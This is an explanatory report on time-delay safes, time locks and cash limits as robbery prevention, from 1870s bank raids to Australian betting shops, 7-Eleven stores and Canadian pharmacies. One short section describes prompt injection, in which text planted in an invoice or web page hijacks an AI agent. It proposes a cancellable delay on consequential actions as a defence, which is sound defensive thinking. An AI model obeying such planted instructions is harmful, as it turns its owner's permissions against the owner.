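# Time-Delay Safes and Delay as a Crime-Prevention Measure, from Robbery to Hijacked AI Agents

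## What is a time-delay safe, and what is it meant to prevent?

A time-delay safe stays shut for a set period, usually several minutes, after someone enters the correct code. Banks, betting shops, pharmacies and other businesses that keep cash or drugs use them mainly to prevent robbery. A robber can force an employee to enter the code, but neither of them can shorten the delay.

*Holdup Delay Locks* (Dunckel, 1988) describes how the dial-operated version works. An employee dials the combination, which starts a timer that runs for 4 to 30 minutes, usually 15. The employee then has 2 or 3 minutes to make the last turn of the dial, which draws back the bolt. An employee who misses that window has to dial again and wait out the full delay. The window has its own weaknesses, but without it, anyone who came along later in the day could open a safe that had finished its countdown. The delay also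 inconveniences honest staff, who have to anticipate the change they need 15 minutes ahead.

Electronic locks work the same way but use a keypad. On some, the user enters the code twice, once to start the timer and once to open the door after the wait. Many also accept a duress code, which a threatened employee can enter in place of the usual one. It starts the same countdown, so the robber sees nothing odd, but it also sends a silent alarm to a monitoring centre. With a 15-minute delay, the police then have up to 15 minutes to arrive before the door can open.

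### The older time lock

The time lock, an older device with a similar name, keeps a safe or vault shut until a preset hour, even from someone who has the combination. James Sargent, a lockmaker in Rochester, New York, explained the need for it in a July 1875 patent, *Improvement in time-locks*. He wrote that banks relied on combination or key locks, and that burglars "can force the holders of the combination or key to unlock the door".

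Sargent's lock had a dial marked in hours, up to 48 or however long the bank's longest closure lasted, such as Saturday night to Monday morning. At closing time, the banker turned the dial back by the number of hours he wanted. Clockwork carried it forward again to zero, where a pin struck a lever and freed the bolt. Until then, even the banker could not open the vault with the right combination. Sargent preferred to install two clock movements, either of which could free the bolt, so that the bank would not be locked out of its own vault if one stopped. He also kept the time lock separate from the combination lock, and the door opened only when both had released. Some banks had previously used a time lock alone, which let anyone open the vault once the set time had passed.

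A time lock counts down to an hour that somebody chose the evening before, while a time-delay lock starts counting when somebody enters the code. The time lock guards nights and weekends. It is normally off during business hours, when the bank needs its money, so the time-delay lock covers those hours.

Robbers created the market for the time lock. According to *A brief history of the time lock industry*, a collector's account, safes had improved so much by the 1870s that only the most experienced burglars could open one before morning, so gangs turned to the people who knew the combination. A companion page, *Short-lived time lock companies*, describes the "masked robbery" of the period, in which a gang went to the home of the cashier or bank president at night and forced him to reveal the combination. Telephones and central alarms were not yet widely used, so in a small town the robbers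 could have the whole night to empty the safe.

Before his time lock, Sargent proposed that two people hold different combinations, so that a gang would have to bring both of them to the door. The Hagley Museum quotes the proposal from his patent of December 1868. Time locks already existed, but bankers disliked a lock "that barred friend as well as foe", according to Erroll and Erroll's *The Glory Of American Locks* in Invention & Technology. They write that bankers changed their minds because of a series of robberies in the late 1860s in which gangs kidnapped bank managers. In 1874 Sargent's company brought out the first time lock to sell in large numbers. It cost about $400, and a time lock could cost as much as the safe it went into.

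### Great Barrington and Northampton

Two raids in western Massachusetts, eight months apart, show the difference. The National Mahaiwe Bank in Great Barrington installed one of Sargent's time locks on a Tuesday in May 1875. That Friday night, eight masked men broke into the house where Frederick Deland, the bank's cashier, lived with his parents and sister. The best evidence for what followed is a letter Deland wrote to his uncle within days, quoted at length in The Berkshire Edge's *The perilous lives of Great Barrington’s 49th Regiment volunteers*.

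The gang wanted the bank keys. Deland told them about the new lock, but their leader did not take his word for it. He left with the key, came back agitated an hour later, and marched Deland to the vault. Deland undid the combination lock, but the bolts would not move. The leader tried and failed too. On the way back, he asked what day the bank had installed the lock and conceded that it was "a pretty good thing".

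The bank lost nothing from its vault, and Deland wrote with some bitterness that "our family were the only sufferers." The gang handcuffed the family, tied them with rope, took several bearer bonds from a desk and left. Deland's father, who was already ill, died within a month.

On the night of January 25, 1876, five masked men entered the house of John Whittelsey, cashier of the Northampton National Bank, and tied up everyone in it. The fullest account is in Moffett's *True Detective Stories from the Archives of the Pinkertons* (1897). Whittelsey first gave the men false numbers, and they caught him by asking him to repeat them. They then beat him for three hours, until he gave up the real combination towards four in the morning. They got into the vault and broke the dials off its door before leaving the bank. The bank had to send to New York for an expert to open it, and did not learn what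 it had lost until late the next night. Moffett put the haul at $1.25 million; Mass Moments, a Massachusetts history site, puts it at $1.6 million.

Whittelsey, the cashier, had previously known only half of the combination, and a clerk had known the rest. A safe company employee who was secretly working with the gang persuaded the directors to give Whittelsey all of it. That undid the precaution Sargent had recommended in 1868.

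The Northampton bank probably had no time lock in operation when it was robbed. The robbers used Whittelsey's figures to open the vault before daylight, which a time lock set for business hours would have prevented. An early newspaper report, which survives in summary in Bank Note History's *Northampton NB/Northampton NB & TC, Northampton, MA (Charter 1018)*, did mention a "chronometer lock" with a four-part key, one part of which the cashier held. But it also wrongly reported that the robbers had failed to open the vault, which experts found plundered when they forced the door. A later report described the lock as a double-dial combination lock, only a few months old.

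The gang's treatment of him is less certain than the theft. Moffett was writing popular detective stories from a detective agency's files nearly two decades later, and the account in Bank Note History calls the thieves "extremely amiable and loquacious". In both accounts, the thieves spent about three or four hours in the house before they went to the bank.

"Red" Leary may link the two raids. The Berkshire Edge names him as the purported leader at Great Barrington, and Moffett lists him in the gang that robbed Northampton. A robber who fails against a time lock and then succeeds at a bank without one would be a clear example of what criminologists call displacement, in which crime prevented in one place, time or form reappears in another. But the evidence for displacement here is thin, because the Northampton gang was always looking for the next weak bank and had been considering that town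 for several months.

### Robbery, burglary and the money within reach

Both raids combined burglary and robbery. Burglary means entering a building unlawfully in order to steal, often when nobody is there. Robbery means taking property from a person by force or threat. The Northampton gang also committed burglaries without robbery. In Quincy, Illinois, in 1874, they cut down into a bank vault from the rooms above, re-laying the floor each morning so that nobody noticed. They then used an air pump to draw gunpowder into the door seams of the safes inside and blew them open. Time locks and time-delay locks work against someone who gets in by way of an employee, so they don't hinder burglars who cut through the ceiling.

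A time-delay safe does little good if the till beside it holds the day's takings. Businesses therefore combine it with a cash limit, a rule or device that caps how much money anyone can reach at once. A shop may tell its cashiers to keep no more than a fixed sum in the drawer and put the rest in a drop safe, which has a deposit slot and a door the cashier cannot open. Dunckel suggested using two safes, a convenient one for everyday use and a second, out of public sight, with the delay timer. A robber can immediately take what is in the drawer or the first safe but has to wait for the rest.

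### Where delay fits in crime prevention

Criminologists class such devices as situational crime prevention, which means changing the setting of a crime so that it takes more effort, carries more risk or brings less reward. In *Situational Crime Prevention*, Clarke (1997) traced the approach to British government research on young offenders in the 1960s and 1970s. The researchers found that whether a youth absconded or reoffended while living in a training school or probation hostel seemed to depend more on how the institution was run than on his personality or background. This suggests that managers may be able to reduce crime by changing the setting, without having to reform offenders.

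The standard objection is that offenders blocked from one target will find another, which is known as displacement. Clarke replied that studies had generally found rather little displacement. He also insisted that measures be tailored to a very specific kind of crime. Burglars who come on foot for cash and jewellery may call for different precautions from those who come by car for televisions.

Clarke's 1997 scheme addressed effort, risk, reward and excuses. By 2003, he and Derek Cornish had a table of 25 techniques under five aims: increase the effort, increase the risks, reduce the rewards, reduce provocations and remove excuses. They published it in a reply to a critic of the approach, according to Evidence-Based Policing's *Refresher*. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime reproduces the table in *25 Opportunity reducing techniques*.

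Delay fits partly under effort and partly under risk. The first technique under effort is target hardening, which means making a target physically harder or slower to attack, as steering-column locks and anti-robbery screens do. A time-delay safe does slow the robber down, but standing in a shop for 15 minutes takes no strength or skill. Much of the effect should come through risk, because a customer may walk in or the police may arrive during the wait.

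Cash limits reduce the reward for robbery, and so does a time delay if the robber won't wait for the safe to open. But the delay could also provoke an armed robber, who may become more agitated during a fifteen-minute wait. It does little to remove offenders' excuses for the crime.

Clarke's definition depends on how offenders judge a situation, so it covers only part of what a delay can do. A delay can work by deterrence, where an attacker decides not to try, or gives up, because of what he expects to happen. It can also work by interdiction, which stops an attack already under way before it does its damage. Great Barrington was interdiction, at least of the theft. The gang raided the house, terrorised the family and got as far as the vault door, and the leader's question about the date suggests that they had not known of the lock. If the leader had heard of it beforehand and stayed away,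 that would have been deterrence, and the Delands would have been spared the raid.

In September 1876, Jesse James's gang raided a bank in Northfield, Minnesota, in daylight. They ordered the acting cashier, Joseph Lee Heywood, to open the safe, and he insisted that he could not because of its time lock. *Attack on Northfield National Bank*, an account by the US bank regulator, the OCC, says the safe was unlocked. The robbers believed Heywood and never tried the door, though a gun battle with the townspeople outside also gave them little time to check. They got away with $26.70 and left about $15,000 behind. Heywood's claim protected the money, but one of the robbers shot him dead.

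Deterrence and interdiction should show up differently in the evidence on modern safes. Deterrence should lower the number of robberies, but it depends on robbers knowing about the wait in advance, which is why businesses advertise it. Interdiction should lower how much robbers steal, and it can work even on a robber who has never heard of the device, as long as he leaves or the police arrive before the door opens.

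### Delay for AI agents

Some people now propose a similar delay for AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by using tools such as email, browsers, code or payment accounts. Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants text in an invoice or a web page, worded so that the agent treats it as an instruction. If this works, the agent is hijacked and carries out an outsider's instructions with its owner's permissions, much as Whittelsey's combination opened the vault for the men who had forced it out of him. Checking the agent's credentials does not help, because they are genuine. Under the proposal, consequential actions, such as a large payment or the deletion of records, would be held for a set period after the agent requests them, and the owner could cancel them during that time. Unlike a robber waiting in a shop, the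 attacker may be on another continent, where the delay does not add to the risk of being caught by the police.

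## Do time-delay safes and cash limits reduce robberies of shops, betting offices, buses and banks?

Robberies have usually fallen after businesses brought in time-delay safes and cash limits, but it is much less clear how much of the fall the delay caused. A business that buys a time-delay safe and limits the cash in its tills may also put up notices, train staff and install cameras at about the same time. The study that comes closest to testing the delay followed betting offices in Australia, where robberies fell by two-thirds.

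### Betting offices in Victoria

In the 1980s, the Totalizator Agency Board (TAB), a state agency, ran about 430 betting outlets in Victoria, mostly small shops with four or five selling positions. It introduced three measures against robbery. In late 1980, it gave sales staff a cash box with a time lock. In late 1981, it limited the cash in each drawer to A$500, a limit it later adjusted to suit each shop's trade. In late 1987, it fitted time locks to the main safes. It left out only country offices at very low risk. Notices at the entrances advertised the measures.

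Clarke and McGrath (1990), in *Cash Reduction and Robbery Prevention in Australian Betting Shops*, compared robberies of TAB betting shops with robberies of banks and of commercial premises generally. They call the locks used in the shops "time locks", but staff needed the money during opening hours, so these were probably time-delay locks as this report uses the term. They do not say how long the wait was.

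Clarke and McGrath set out to explain a decline in robberies that had already been observed. Research on armed robbery in Victoria in 1989 had shown that TAB robberies were declining while others increased, and TAB's security manager suggested that the cash measures were responsible. Clarke and McGrath then took yearly counts from the police Armed Robbery Squad, which closely matched TAB's own records. TAB would not release the amounts stolen, so the table gives the average take as a percentage of its 1979 level.

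| Year | Betting offices | Banks | All commercial premises | Average take, betting offices (1979 = 100) | New measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1979 | 40 | 35 | 303 | 100 | |
| 1980 | 47 | 44 | 343 | 45 | Cash boxes (late in year) |
| 1981 | 20 | 40 | 273 | 25 | Cash limit (late in year) |
| 1982 | 16 | 60 | 304 | 28 | |
| 1983 | 11 | 104 | 400 | 23 | |
| 1984 | 14 | 96 | 295 | 93 | |
| 1985 | 16 | 86 | 324 | 39 | |
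| 1986 | 10 | 81 | 400 | 18 | |
| 1987 | 28 | 129 | 437 | 119 | Locks on main safes (late in year) |
| 1988 | 14 | 61 | 262 | 91 | |

Robberies of TAB betting offices fell from an average of 43.5 a year in 1979 and 1980 to 14.5 a year over the next six years. Over the same period, the yearly average for all commercial premises rose only slightly, from 323 to 333, and bank robberies roughly doubled, from about 40 a year to 78. A general decline in robbery therefore cannot explain the fall at the betting offices.

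The fall in the number of robberies suggests deterrence, and the notices at the entrances probably helped. The amounts stolen are harder to interpret. The average take fell to about a quarter of its 1979 level in 1981–83, but more than half of that drop came in 1980, and the boxes arrived only at the end of that year. The average jumped back to 93 in 1984, which Clarke and McGrath could not explain, and was high again in 1987 and 1988.

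Clarke and McGrath give TAB's total loss for 1981–86 as A$157,064, which makes it possible to estimate the sums that TAB withheld. Together with the yearly counts, this total implies an average take of roughly A$4,700 in 1979 and A$5,700 in 1987. Four or five drawers at the original limit would hold only A$2,000 to A$2,500, so in 1984, 1987 and 1988 the average robber left with more than the drawers should have contained. TAB may have raised the limits, staff may have ignored them, or robbers may have been getting into the main safes. Robbers getting into the main safes would explain why TAB put time locks on them in late 1987, but then the average take should have dropped in 1988, and it was still 91. With only 14 robberies that year, one or two very large hauls could have raised the average.

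Robberies of the betting offices also rose from 10 to 28 in 1987, although the boxes and the cash limit had been in place for years. Bank robberies and commercial robberies both reached their highest levels of the decade that year. Even so, the rise suggests that the measures protected the betting offices less than they had seemed to in the early 1980s.

After TAB's main safes got their locks, its robberies halved. But bank robberies also halved, and commercial robberies fell by 40%, so the betting offices did little or no better than banks and other businesses. In the first half of 1989, TAB had a single robbery, for A$5. Clarke and McGrath suggest that word of the new safes had taken time to spread. That may be right, but half a year of data is limited evidence.

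#### Did the cash boxes pay for themselves?

Clarke and McGrath also estimated how much the cash boxes had saved by the end of 1986. They assumed that without the boxes, TAB's robberies would have followed the trend for other premises and the average take would have stayed at its 1979–80 level. On those assumptions, TAB would have lost A$771,209 over the six years. It actually lost A$157,064, a difference of A$614,145. Subtracting the A$360,000 cost of the boxes leaves a net saving of just over A$254,000.

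The result depends heavily on the assumed average take. If the take had stayed at its 1980 level, which was 45 against a two-year average of about 72, the expected loss would fall to about A$480,000. The avoided loss would then be about A$320,000, slightly less than the boxes cost. This seems the fairer baseline, because most of 1980 had passed before anyone installed a box. But the take may have been unusually low in 1980, and the figures vary too much to tell which year was typical.

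The calculation has other gaps, which don't all bias the result in the same direction. It attributes to the boxes any effect the cash limit had from late 1981. It leaves out the inconvenience to staff and customers, but also the harm robberies do to staff. It stops just before 1987, when robbers took about as much from TAB in one year as they had in the previous six.

#### Delay or less cash?

The study cannot separate the effect of making robbers wait from the effect of leaving them less to take. TAB had the boxes without a cash limit only in 1981. Robberies fell by 57% that year, compared with 20% for all commercial premises and 9% for banks. This is the study's best evidence for delay, and it's fairly encouraging. But 1980 had been TAB's worst year in the series, so some fall was likely anyway. The boxes also took money out of the drawer even without a cash limit, so someone who read the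 notice and walked away may have been put off by the wait or by how little there was to grab.

TAB gave nearly all its offices the same measures at the same time, as a business worried about its staff reasonably would. It could have separated the effects of the two measures by giving some offices boxes and others only a cash limit.

### Buses

New York's buses offer a clearer test, though only of the cash limit. Robberies of bus drivers rose suddenly in 1968 and 1969. The city then required exact fares, so drivers no longer had to carry change. Chaiken, Lawless and Stevenson (1974), in *The Impact of Police Activity on Crime*, found that this nearly eliminated robberies of drivers, although subway robberies rose back to the level otherwise expected. Clarke and McGrath cite a 1970 Stanford Research Institute report with much the same finding for 18 other cities that combined safes on buses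 with flat fares.

This is probably the largest effect in the literature, but it did not come from delay. The driver had no money to hand over, however long the robber waited. Few other businesses can copy this, because it works only where staff take money and never pay any out. Betting offices have to pay winners and shops have to give change, so they must keep some cash within reach.

### Convenience stores

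The best-designed experiment took place in 7-Eleven stores in southern California. For *Robbery Deterrence*, Crow and Bull (1975) worked with Southland, the chain's owner, and a team that included former armed robbers. They divided 120 all-night stores into two groups of sixty, closely matched on how often they had been robbed and how attractive they looked as targets. A coin toss decided which group would get the programme.

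The programme tried to make each store look like a poor target. Signs said that the register held less than $35 at night and that the clerk could not open the safe. The team trained clerks to put large bills into the drop safe, greet everyone who came in and keep the windows clear. Most of the building work was never done; for example, the team recommended new outside lighting at 58 stores, but only two got it.

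Over eight months, the untreated stores had 57 robberies and the treated stores had 40, which is 30% fewer. Crow and Bull put the probability of this happening by chance at 2%, but that is the probability of a split of exactly 57 to 40. The usual test calculates how often chance would produce a split at least that uneven, which is about 5% of the time counting only splits in favour of the treated stores, and about 10% counting both directions. Even these percentages are too low, because the calculation assumes that robberies are independent, and robbers returned to the same few stores. In the earlier data, 27% of the stores had 72% of the robberies. The experiment therefore makes it likely that the programme worked, but does not prove it.

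The amount stolen per robbery did not differ between the groups, although the training had stressed keeping little cash in the register. Clerks may not have followed this advice. Crow and Bull noted that many kept a hidden stash of change near the register. If the amount of cash didn't fall, any reduction in robberies must have come from something else, such as the signs or the more alert staff. Crow and Bull concluded that the effect of reduced cash on the number of robberies was unknown, and they recommended testing it.

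Southland still adopted a drop slot into a time-release safe, along with procedures to keep cash levels very low, according to Security Magazine. In a paper that Clarke and McGrath summarise, Scott and colleagues reported that the chain's average loss per robbery halved between 1975 and 1980 and then fell below US$100. Most of the robbers they interviewed said they would not take the risk for less than that. Those answers are consistent with cash limits deterring robbery, though robbers may not act as they say they would.

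*Effectiveness of Crime Prevention Through Environmental Design (CPTED) in Reducing Robberies* (Casteel and Peek-Asa, 2000) collects later figures for 7-Eleven. One report found that robberies had fallen by 65% nationally since the programme began. Another found a fall of 70% and an average loss of $37, but by then the company had also installed cameras and alarms. Neither report had a comparison group. In Gainesville, Florida, robberies at 7-Eleven followed no consistent trend, and only one other chain in the city had more robberies.

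#### Florida's mixed results

In a 1988 conference paper, which Clarke and McGrath also summarise, Hunter looked at Florida convenience stores with signs saying that they used a drop safe or time-release safe and that the clerk had little cash. Stores with these signs were just as likely to be robbed as stores without them. This suggests that a sign alone isn't enough, but it doesn't show that the signs failed, because stores with a robbery problem have more reason to put up signs, and that could hide a real benefit.

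Robbers may also disbelieve the signs. Crow and Bull warned against bluffing, because staff turnover was high and clerks talked to customers. Once robbers learn that clerks in some stores can open the safe despite the signs, they may not believe a clerk elsewhere who truthfully says he can't.

From July 1986, Gainesville required convenience stores to post signs about cash handling and access to the safe, keep the register visible, light the parking lot, install cameras and train late-night staff. Robberies then rose by 130%. In early 1987, the city also required two clerks, and robberies fell by 65%. At first sight, the second clerk caused the fall and the cash measures had no effect.

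Casteel and Peek-Asa are more cautious. Robberies had already been rising before the first ordinance, and stores may have become more likely to report them. The city's police chief also said that robberies had started to fall before the second clerk was required, partly because of the cash and visibility rules. Every store with two clerks also had the earlier measures, so it's impossible to tell how well a second clerk would have prevented robberies without them.

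In *An Examination of Situational Crime Prevention Strategies Across Convenience Stores*, Exum, Kuhns and colleagues (2010) examined which commonly recommended measures were associated with less robbery at 295 convenience stores and 321 fast-food restaurants in Charlotte, North Carolina. Many target-hardening measures made no difference in either kind of business, and those that did help generally helped in only one. This fits Clarke's view that prevention has to suit a very specific crime, and it is a reason to be careful about applying the Victorian results to other businesses.

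### Banks and British betting shops

Some banks combine a cash limit with a delay by using cash dispensing units. Each unit releases only a limited amount and stands away from the counter, so a teller has to leave the window to withdraw money. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of Bank Robbery*, one Canadian bank reduced robberies by 65% in two years by using these units, which is close to the fall in Victoria. But the guide does not say how many robberies the bank had before or whether robberies also fell at other banks in the area. It also warns that banks use many responses together, which makes it hard to assess any one of them.

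The machine caps the amount a robber can take, lengthens the robbery and moves the teller away from the robber. Any of these could deter robbers, so, as with TAB's cash boxes, it is hard to tell how much the delay contributes.

A more recent and larger example comes from British bookmakers. Armed robberies of London betting shops had been increasing since 2006. The Metropolitan Police's Flying Squad, which handles armed robbery, then set up the Safe Bet Alliance with the bookmakers. It started in March 2009, according to Professional Security's *Safe Bet Alliance hailed*. Over the following year, companies trained staff and installed cameras, remote door locks and other devices. By 2010/11, all the major London bookmakers met the Alliance's standards. The Association of British Bookmakers says an updated version of the Alliance's code also covers time-delayed safes, keeping minimal cash on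 the premises and secure areas where staff can retreat.

Professional Security reports that armed robberies peaked at 403 in 2009/10 and that offences then fell by 46%, or by more than 215, in 12 months. These figures are inconsistent, because 46% of 403 is about 185. In a later Professional Security article, the Alliance's chair said that London robberies fell by 60% in two years. A bookmaker's statement in PoliticsHome's *Betting Shops Safer Than Food Stores, Clothes Shops and Pubs* cites a police figure of a 42.7% fall in betting-shop crime between 2010 and 2013, which may include crimes other than robbery.

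All of these figures show a large fall, so there probably was one, but its cause is less clear. The comparison starts from the worst year, and numbers often fall after a peak whatever anyone does. The detection rate also rose to 55%, so the police may have been arresting people who would otherwise have robbed more shops. The time-delay safe was at most one of many measures. The Home Office told Parliament that it had made no specific assessment of the Alliance's effect in Yorkshire.

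Betting shops also remained frequent targets. The Guardian's *Betting shops odds-on favourites to be targeted by robbers, police warn* (2016) cites Flying Squad officers as saying that betting shops were the target of almost 40% of serious crime against businesses in the previous year. This share could have stayed high even as the number of robberies fell.

Ekblom's earlier study of robberies at London sub-post offices (small local branches) shows why a comparison group matters. After the Post Office introduced a security programme, robberies fell to less than half their peak. But robberies of other premises in London had peaked at about the same time, so Ekblom could not say how much of the fall was due to the programme. Much of the Victorian study's value comes from including a comparison of this kind, which the published figures for the Safe Bet Alliance lack.

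### Reviews of the evidence

Casteel and Peek-Asa's review covers 26 studies of crime prevention through environmental design, which means changing the layout and running of a place to discourage crime. Sixteen met the stricter of two standards, which required some comparison between periods or groups. Fourteen of the 16 came from the United States, and only one, Crow and Bull's, was a randomised experiment. The studies differed too much for the reviewers to calculate a pooled effect.

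The College of Policing's *Crime prevention through environmental design* (2017), which summarises this review for British police, gives an average fall in robberies of 30% across the 16 studies. It rates the evidence as low in quality because all the studies date from before 2000 and most had weak designs. It also states that the evidence overall suggests no impact on crime, though some studies point to fewer robberies. The average therefore only roughly describes what these studies reported, and is a poor guide to what another business should expect.

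The review is an even poorer guide to time-delay safes. Its 16 studies include evaluations of guards, alarms, cameras, second clerks and packages of measures. Only Clarke and McGrath's deals specifically with cash handling. The review treats 1979–87 as the period before the measures and 1988 as the period after, which gives a fall of 38% for betting offices and 19% for banks. But TAB had been using the cash boxes since late 1980, so seven of the nine "before" years came after the first measure. Clarke and McGrath counted from the arrival of the boxes, which gives the fall of two-thirds. The review's figure can only show the effect of the locks on the main safes, and it rests on a single year in which robberies were falling everywhere.

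The review offers some mild support for simple measures. Robberies fell by a median of 34% in programmes that changed only store design, training, staffing or cash handling, and by a median of 25% in those that also included equipment such as cameras and alarms. But these were different programmes in different places, and the gap is small compared with the spread of results. Casteel and Peek-Asa also suspected that businesses were less willing to publish failures, which would make every kind of programme look more effective than it was.

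Many businesses also did not do what the programmes asked, and in two of the studies average compliance was below 30%. The measures may work better than the results suggest, because few stores properly tried them. But the stores that complied may have been better run to begin with, and would have had fewer robberies anyway.

Newer research has not filled the gap. In July 2026, the College's page still relied only on the 2000 review. *Differences in Robbery Prevention Strategies Across Retail Business Types* (Davis, Casteel and colleagues, 2019) reports that studies of individual measures conflict. It measured how widely businesses had adopted the measures but did not estimate their effect on robbery. Among 149 American businesses, liquor stores, groceries, pharmacies, restaurants and bars were less likely than convenience stores to have cash control procedures. Only about a quarter of the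 businesses had adequate signs saying that they kept little cash, although such signs are among the cheapest measures available.

The convenience-store trade body NACS still recommends time-release safes, in advice it updated in 2026. It reasons that robbers won't risk capture by waiting for the safe to release the money, and it tells stores to post signs about how little cash they have on hand.

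## What happened when pharmacies had to lock opioids behind a delay?

The largest recent test of time-delay safes has been in Canadian pharmacies. Since 2015, several provinces have required every community pharmacy to keep its opioids in one, and pharmacy robberies fell steeply in the three provinces with published figures. Opioids are strong painkillers such as oxycodone, morphine and fentanyl, and robbers usually took them to resell.

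The best evidence comes from British Columbia, which acted first. Andresen, Mann and colleagues (2019), in *An evaluation of bylaw and policy changes on pharmacy robberies*, estimated that the province's rules cut pharmacy robberies in Vancouver by more than 80%. Robberies appear to have fallen about as much in Alberta and Ontario, but the evidence there is only raw counts.

### British Columbia's rules

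Pharmacy robberies in the Lower Mainland, the area around Vancouver, rose by 200% from 2012 to 2013. The Abbotsford News attributed that figure to the College of Pharmacists of British Columbia, the profession's regulator. Robbers had weapons in 92% of cases. The average robbery took less than two minutes, and some took less than 35 seconds.

The College's new rules took effect on September 15, 2015. Pharmacies had to keep narcotics and other controlled drugs in a locked metal safe with a delay of at least five minutes, more than twice as long as the average robbery. They also needed security cameras, motion sensors in the dispensary, and signs about the cameras, the time-delay safe and the limited stock of the drugs that robbers wanted. If the public could get into the dispensary when no pharmacist was there, usually after it had closed for the day, the pharmacy needed a monitored alarm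 and physical barriers as well.

The College of Pharmacists of British Columbia advertised the safes in print, on radio and on television. Existing pharmacies had three years to comply, but the College told the researchers that the vast majority had done so by the start date.

### What the evaluation found

Andresen and colleagues used monthly police counts of pharmacy robberies up to April 2017. The counts began in 2001 for the city of Vancouver and in 2006 for Vancouver Island, the Interior and the rest of the Lower Mainland. They tested whether each region's series changed when the rules came in.

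They used a negative binomial regression, a method for counting rare events that vary more from month to month than a simple random process would produce. In outline, the model was:

log(expected robberies in a month) = a + b × rules + c × months since the rules + background trend + season + days in the month

Here "rules" is 0 before September 2015 and 1 afterwards, with 0.5 for September because the rules began mid-month. A negative b means robberies dropped at once, and a negative c means they kept falling month by month. The model uses logarithms, so each coefficient can be converted to a percentage. Vancouver's b was −1.781, and e^−1.781 is about 0.17, so robberies dropped to about 17% of the level the model would otherwise have predicted, a fall of 83%.

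For each region, the researchers fitted a full model with every variable and a reduced model, from which they removed the statistically insignificant variables one at a time. The percentages in brackets in the table are significance levels. A result significant at 5% would turn up less than 5% of the time if the rules had no effect.

| Region | Full model: immediate change | Full model: further change each month | Reduced model |
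|---|---|---|---|
| Vancouver | −83% (5%) | −11% (not significant) | −94% at once (1%) |
| Rest of Lower Mainland | −47% (not significant) | −12% (not significant) | −20% a month (1%) |
| Interior | +4% (not significant) | −20% a month (10%) | −19% a month (10%) |
| Vancouver Island | +9% (not significant) | −8% (not significant) | No effect of the rules |

Vancouver has the strongest result, but its size is uncertain. The standard error of the 83% estimate implies a 95% range of 30% to 96% for the fall in robberies. The reduced model's 94% estimate looks more precise but depends on the stronger assumption that robberies would otherwise have kept growing by 2.6% a month, doubling about every 27 months. If that growth had already stopped before the rules, 94% is too high. Still, Vancouver's counts were close to zero in the last three half-years, so any sensible baseline would give a large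 fall.

A fall of 20% a month leaves about 7% of the original robberies after a year. In the Lower Mainland outside Vancouver, this result is highly significant in the reduced model, but none of the variables in the full model was significant. The reduced model also has no background trend, although Andresen and colleagues describe robberies there as unstable but decreasing from 2009. Its estimate of the rules' effect therefore probably includes some of a decline that had already begun.

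The Interior's result, by contrast, appears in both models, and the background trend remains in each. But it is significant only at the 10% level, not at the more common 5% level.

The Vancouver Island result is too imprecise to show whether the rules worked there. The estimated immediate change ranges from a 96% fall to a thirtyfold increase, so the study could not have detected even a very large effect. The researchers attribute this to the small number of robberies.

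### How much of the fall did the rules cause?

Although Andresen and colleagues write of "strong evidence" that the rules reduced robberies, it is safer to rely on their caveat that "we cannot claim causality" from a study of this design.

One problem is that Vancouver's robberies appear to have started falling in 2014, a year before the rules. Andresen and colleagues reply that April and July 2013 had an unusual number of robberies, and that the 2013 surge effectively disappears if those two months are set to their expected values. On this view, the fall in 2014 was a return to normal. That's plausible, although adjusting the worst months after seeing the data will make any peak look smaller.

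Counts for the whole province support their case better. The College of Pharmacists of British Columbia's *DRUGSAFEBC UPDATE* (2016) gives 39 reported robberies in 2014 and 41 between January and September 14, 2015. Robberies just before the rules were therefore about one and a half times as frequent as in the previous year. Pharmacies may have become more likely to report robberies as the College drew attention to them, and Vancouver may have been improving while other places got worse. But robberies across the province don't seem to have been declining when the rules came in.

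Andresen and colleagues also compared pharmacy robberies with robberies of all kinds. Total robberies in Vancouver had been falling since 1998, while pharmacy robberies had been rising since 2006, so the general trend can't explain the sudden change in pharmacies. Local police leaders said no change in police activity could explain it either. It is also unlikely that many pharmacists happened to tighten security on their own at the same time.

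The drug market is harder to rule out as an explanation. Illicit fentanyl was reaching British Columbia around the time the rules came in, and dealers who could buy it cheaply might have had less reason to rob pharmacies. Andresen and colleagues reply that the opioid crisis spiked about a year after the rules. They add that most pharmacies stock fentanyl, so robbers would still have had a reason to come, but this reply is weak because a dealer who can easily get fentanyl elsewhere doesn't need to rob a pharmacy for it. A better answer is that pharmacy robberies in Ontario surged in 2021 and 2022, years after illicit fentanyl had reached Canada, and robbers were still taking oxycodone, morphine and fentanyl.

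The study can't separate the effect of the delay from the effects of the other measures introduced with it. The motion sensors, alarms and barriers probably don't explain the fall in daytime robberies, since they mostly protect a dispensary when nobody is working in it, but the safe, cameras, signs and advertising all might. The signs also mentioned the limited stock of targeted drugs, so the prospect of a smaller haul may have deterred robbers, as it may have in Victoria's betting offices.

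The researchers also had no usable data on burglary, so they could not check whether thieves had switched to breaking in at night. The study has no data on how much robbers took either, so it can't show any interdiction.

The regulator also had a stake in the result. The College paid for the study, and the five authors include Bob Nakagawa, who was its registrar when it launched the rules, and a member of the Vancouver police. The paper states that the College had no role in the design or analysis. The full tables are public, and several of the doubts above come from them, but it would be useful for a separate team to check the findings using the same data.

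### Ontario

The Ontario College of Pharmacists, the province's regulator, announced a similar rule in March 2023, again with a delay of at least five minutes. By April 2024, all of the province's roughly 4,900 pharmacies had reported using the safes, according to the college's *Time-delayed safes for securing narcotics now fully implemented* (2024).

Toronto police credited time-delay safes with a drop in pharmacy robberies. According to Global News (2024), the city had 49 pharmacy robberies in 2021, 123 in 2022 and 94 in 2023. By April 10, 2024, there had been 10 that year, compared with 60 by the same date in 2023, a drop police put at 82%.

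That comparison starts from an exceptionally bad few months. If 60 of the 94 robberies in 2023 had happened by early April, only 34 happened in the rest of the year. That works out to about 18 a month at the start of 2023 and about four a month afterward, compared with about three a month in early 2024. Most of the drop had come by the spring of 2023, within weeks of the regulator's announcement and a year before the regulator reported that every pharmacy had a safe.

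Some pharmacies had installed safes early, and publicity may have deterred robbers before the rest installed them. But CP24 reported that police had also arrested ten people, six of them youths, over 26 violent pharmacy robberies in the Toronto area between December 8, 2022 and February 10, 2023. If a few groups were responsible for much of the surge, those arrests alone could have stopped a good part of it. At the news conference announcing the arrests, police also advised pharmacies to buy cameras, panic alarms and time-delay safes.

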